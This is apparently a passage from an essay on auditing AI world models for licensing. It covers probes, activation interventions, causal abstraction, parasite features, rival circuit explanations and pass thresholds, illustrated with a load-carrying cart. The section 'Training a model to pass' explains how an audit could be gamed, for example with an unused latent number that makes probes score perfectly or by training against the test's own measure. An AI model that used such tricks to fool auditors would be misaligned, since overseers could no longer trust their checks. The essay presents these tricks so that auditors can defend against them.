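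Physical trials then test those predictions. The auditor orders full braking at 2 metres per second with 500 kg aboard. If the model predicts that the cart will stop in 0.5 metres and the cart takes 2.0, the cart fails, regardless of the probe score. If the prediction is right despite a poor probe score, the probe is more likely to be at fault than the model.

After an update, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings and first examine the conditions in which their forecasts differ. The probes need refitting even where the forecasts agree, because retraining can rearrange the latent numbers without changing the forecasts.

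| Test | Fault it can find | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards and quantities | A known hazard that no planned test covers | A hazard nobody thought of |
| Probe with controls | A quantity missing from the latent state | A quantity that is present but unused, or used wrongly |
| Activation intervention | A forecast that ignores the quantity | A link that exists only because of the edit |
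| Rollouts against recordings | Forecasts that drift away from real events | Errors on actions absent from the recordings |
| Same state reached in two ways | A forecast that depends on irrelevant history | An error common to both histories |
| Randomly assigned actions | Operators' habits mistaken for physics | Errors on actions too dangerous to try |
| Predicted failures with controls | A shortcut the auditor suspected | A shortcut nobody suspected |
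| Physical trial | A wrong forecast or unsafe action in that condition | Rare failures and untried conditions |
| Comparison after an update | Changed forecasts on stored recordings | Changes in situations nobody stored |

Adding a test helps only if it catches something the others miss. The probe, the activation intervention and the decoded rollouts all work from the same list of quantities, so all three miss any quantity left off the list.

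At least one company already sells something like the internal part of this sequence. Goodfire's *Robotics & Vision*, a page for prospective customers, claims that a team can check from a model's latent space whether it has learned real physical structure, before it generates any frames. Its examples include a robotics model that left many earlier observations unused and a heart-ultrasound model whose training pipeline had let in electrocardiogram signals. Both faults would be worth finding, but these are a vendor's claims, and the page describes no methods and gives no error rates.

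### A map flexible enough to fit anything

To edit the encoded mass or speed, an auditor has to decide which part of the latent state to change. Researchers often use a search procedure to find it, guided by a theory called causal abstraction. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

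For the cart, the algorithm might be "new position equals old position plus speed times time". The auditor takes a base recording, with the cart at 2.0 metres and moving at 0.5 metres per second, and a source recording, with the cart at 5.0 metres and moving at 1.0 metre per second. The auditor copies only the encoded speed from the source into the base and has the network forecast the position one second later. The algorithm gives 3.0 metres. If the network also forecasts 3.0 metres, the swap counts as a match. The share of matches over many pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

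The encoded speed may be spread over many latent numbers, so the search trains an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites the latent state in new coordinates. The edited state is

$$z' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(z_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(z_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

where "swap" replaces the coordinates assigned to speed and leaves the rest of the base unchanged.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect match always exists if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, whatever algorithm the auditor has in mind. The proof makes five assumptions:

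- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the internal numbers produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, and so does the algorithm.

Roughly, if the network's internal numbers identify the input exactly and can also produce any output, a complicated enough map can compute the answer the algorithm requires and set the numbers to produce it. The auditor then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

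The experiments went further than the proof, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. The language models had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training. An auditor with a flexible enough map might therefore seem to find a correct law of braking in an untrained network.

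One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the language-model experiments, the maps' accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's and was close to perfect only at the end of training. But Sutter and colleagues can't justify the restriction in general, since some networks store information nonlinearly, as the highway-manoeuvre network did with its timing. The linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests they had learned part of the task themselves.

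A better defence is to test the map on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map failed. An auditor could likewise fit a map with some loads and test it with others. This defence isn't complete either, because maps in the other experiments worked on unseen test data.

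*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) places the difficulty in an older debate. Early philosophers of computation proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in the right order. Critics argued that such a loose condition makes the claim trivial. Geiger and colleagues keep causal abstraction but ask which maps should be allowed, and think generalisation and prediction are the best places to look. For a licence this seems right, because a regulator needs to know what the cart will do with its next load.

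The theorem's assumptions also suggest which intervention tests remain informative. If the encoder gives light and heavy carts the same latent state, no map can recover the mass. If no latent state makes the model forecast a stop of 2.0 metres, no edit can produce that forecast. A flexible map is most misleading when the latent state contains the mass but the model doesn't use it in its forecasts.

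Latent rollout consistency avoids the problem because it compares latent states without a trained map. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their condition for correct dynamics as closely related to causal abstraction, though an abstraction may omit details that a faithful model must keep.

### A link that exists only during the test

Linear maps can mislead in a subtler way. Suppose the cart's latent state contains a number $a$, which is 1 for a heavy load and −1 for a light one, but no later part of the model uses it. The model forecasts a stopping distance of $1 + b$ metres, where $b$ is another number in the latent state. Since $b$ is 0 for every load, the forecast is 1 metre whatever the mass.

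Now suppose the search picks the sum $a + b$ as the encoded mass and leaves the difference $a - b$ unchanged. For the heavy cart the sum is 1. For the light cart the sum and the difference are both −1. Copying the heavy cart's sum into the light cart's latent state gives a sum of 1 and a difference of −1, so $a$ becomes 0 and $b$ becomes 1. The forecast rises from 1 metre to 2. To the auditor, a heavier load appears to lengthen the stopping distance, although the model's real forecasts never depend on the load.

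Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such false links "parasite features" in their paper *Parasite Features*. Their example is a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no effect on anything. A linear map can combine it with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, so that gender seems to determine the verb's form. They report that a standard search method found parasite features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a genuine feature must pass intervention tests, but that passing doesn't prove a feature is genuine.

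The cart example suggests an additional check: an edit to a quantity should reproduce the difference that the model shows when the quantity really differs. The auditor can compare unedited forecasts for light and heavy carts that are otherwise in the same state. Both forecasts are 1 metre, but the edit produced a difference of 1 metre, so the edit must have created the link between weight and the forecast.

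### Many explanations of one small network

Even without false links, an auditor may find several explanations that all pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One task was the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two methods always give the same answer through different intermediate steps.

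They searched a network with two hidden layers of three neurons in two ways. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Starting from the algorithm, they tested only two candidates and found that both matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

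Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the effect was no longer significant beyond four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These are toy networks, and a function with four input combinations gives an auditor little evidence to rule out rival explanations. A world model that has to predict thousands of different scenes may leave less room for them. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may differ, but they want anyone who claims they do to show why. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related formal point in its definitions, which allow more than one valid map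 between a fixed network and a fixed higher-level model.

Having rival explanations of a network isn't always a problem. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. Physicists already accept something similar, since Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different entities but predict the same motion.

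For a licence, the pragmatic view works only if the surviving explanations agree throughout the operating domain. Suppose the cart's model could be inferring mass either from how slowly the cart accelerates or from the height of the stack. Both explanations fit every recording in which tall stacks were heavy. They disagree about a short stack of steel parts, for which the model's forecast would be far too short if it relies on height. The auditor can test that load without first deciding which explanation is uniquely correct.

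### Intentions, unlisted hazards and diffusion steps

A probe has to be trained on true values. A scale can measure the mass of a load, but no instrument can measure whether a pedestrian at the kerb intends to cross. An auditor could label pedestrians by what they did next, but someone who meant to cross and waited because the car sped up would be labelled as not intending to cross, so the label would partly reflect the car's behaviour. Actors could be told whether to cross, which would make their intentions known, but they may not move like real pedestrians.

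The auditor can still test the model's probabilities. If the model gives each of 1,000 pedestrians a 20% chance of stepping out, about 200 should do so. A model could pass this test by giving everyone the average chance, so passing is weak evidence that it can predict what individuals will do. Checking whether the car could stop if the person did step out is often more useful, since that requires no knowledge of intentions.

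Hazards that nobody listed are harder to audit for. Parmar notes that representational risk, the average gap between a model's predictions and reality, is high when a system meets situations that were rare in its training data. But an auditor can't estimate this risk without a sample of those situations. If a hazard occurs in one drive in 10,000, 5,000 recorded drives have a 61% chance of containing no example of it. An auditor could use incident reports and sudden jumps in a model's prediction error to add hazards to the list, but only after they have appeared on the road. An auditor can find some earlier by asking the people who operate the machine, such as the Uber test operators who had met people crossing between junctions.

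Diffusion models pose a more technical obstacle. An encoder processes a clip once, so an auditor can record each layer's numbers and probe them. A diffusion model runs its network many times as it removes noise. Joseph and colleagues chose encoders partly because spreading the computation over these steps makes it harder to analyze what a model represents. A generator with 30 layers and 50 steps would have 1,500 places to attach a probe. A probe fitted to a late, nearly clean step may not work on an early, noisy one, and later steps could undo an early edit.

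The left-and-right steering by Kneifl and colleagues showed that the obstacle can sometimes be overcome, but an audit of braking would need an edit that changes a distance by the right number of metres.

### Training a model to pass

A developer who knows that an audit will probe for mass can add a training penalty for every misread mass. The mass would then be easy to read, but the forecasts could still respond to it wrongly, as they did to drag in the robot-finger experiment.

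A developer could pass even more easily with an unused neuron like the one Sutter and colleagues imagined. The developer could put a weighing plate under the load, copy its reading into one extra latent number and connect that number to nothing. The cart would drive exactly as before, and the probe would score perfectly. Editing the number directly would expose the trick because no forecast would change. But a search for an alignment map might hide it again by linking the number to one that does control the forecast.

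Developers can spoil a test without meaning to deceive anyone. Joseph and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues titled *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal*. If a developer trains a generator on a reward from V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2's surprise score is no longer independent evidence that the generator's physics is right. The auditor would need real recordings or a measure that wasn't used in the training.

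The auditor can easily take some precautions, such as waiting until the developer has submitted a frozen model before choosing the quantities, and then fitting new probes on new drives. Secrecy has limits, since any competent developer can guess that stopping depends on mass. Physical trials with randomly chosen loads and speeds are harder to exploit. A model that learns to forecast all of them correctly has gained much of the ability the licence requires, at least within the range of the trials. No published study appears to have measured how well such precautions work on a world model.

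### No agreed pass mark

To turn these tests into a rule, a regulator would have to set a passing score, and the research doesn't supply one. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance an alignment map's accuracy against its complexity, so a requirement that 95% of swaps match would mean little unless the rule also specified the type of map.

An auditor who uses a round number as a threshold can also select the wrong model. In their table of CartPole results, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider print latent rollout consistency in bold when it is above 90% at 10 steps. They don't propose this as a safety limit, and an audit that used it as one would pass a version of LeWorldModel that failed the task and reject a version of TD-MPC2 that succeeded.

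For some hazards, an auditor can calculate a limit from the use. If the cart's planner keeps a safety margin of $s$ metres, the model may underestimate the mass by at most

$$m - \hat m \le \frac{2Fs}{v^2}$$

where $\hat m$ is the mass in the model. With a margin of 0.3 metres and the same brakes as before, the limit is 90 kg at 2 metres per second and 360 kg at 1 metre per second. A probe error that is harmless at walking pace could therefore be dangerous at the cart's top speed.

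The calculation also shows why R-squared is a poor pass mark. If loads are spread evenly from 0 to 500 kg, an R-squared of 0.9 corresponds to a typical error of about 46 kg. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one reading in 40 would be more than 90 kg too low.

Such a limit covers one hazard, and only if the planner uses the mass that the probe reads. It also doesn't specify how often the model may exceed it. Engineers can estimate how many collisions would result if one reading in 40, or one in a million, were over the limit, but someone with public authority has to decide how many collisions are acceptable.
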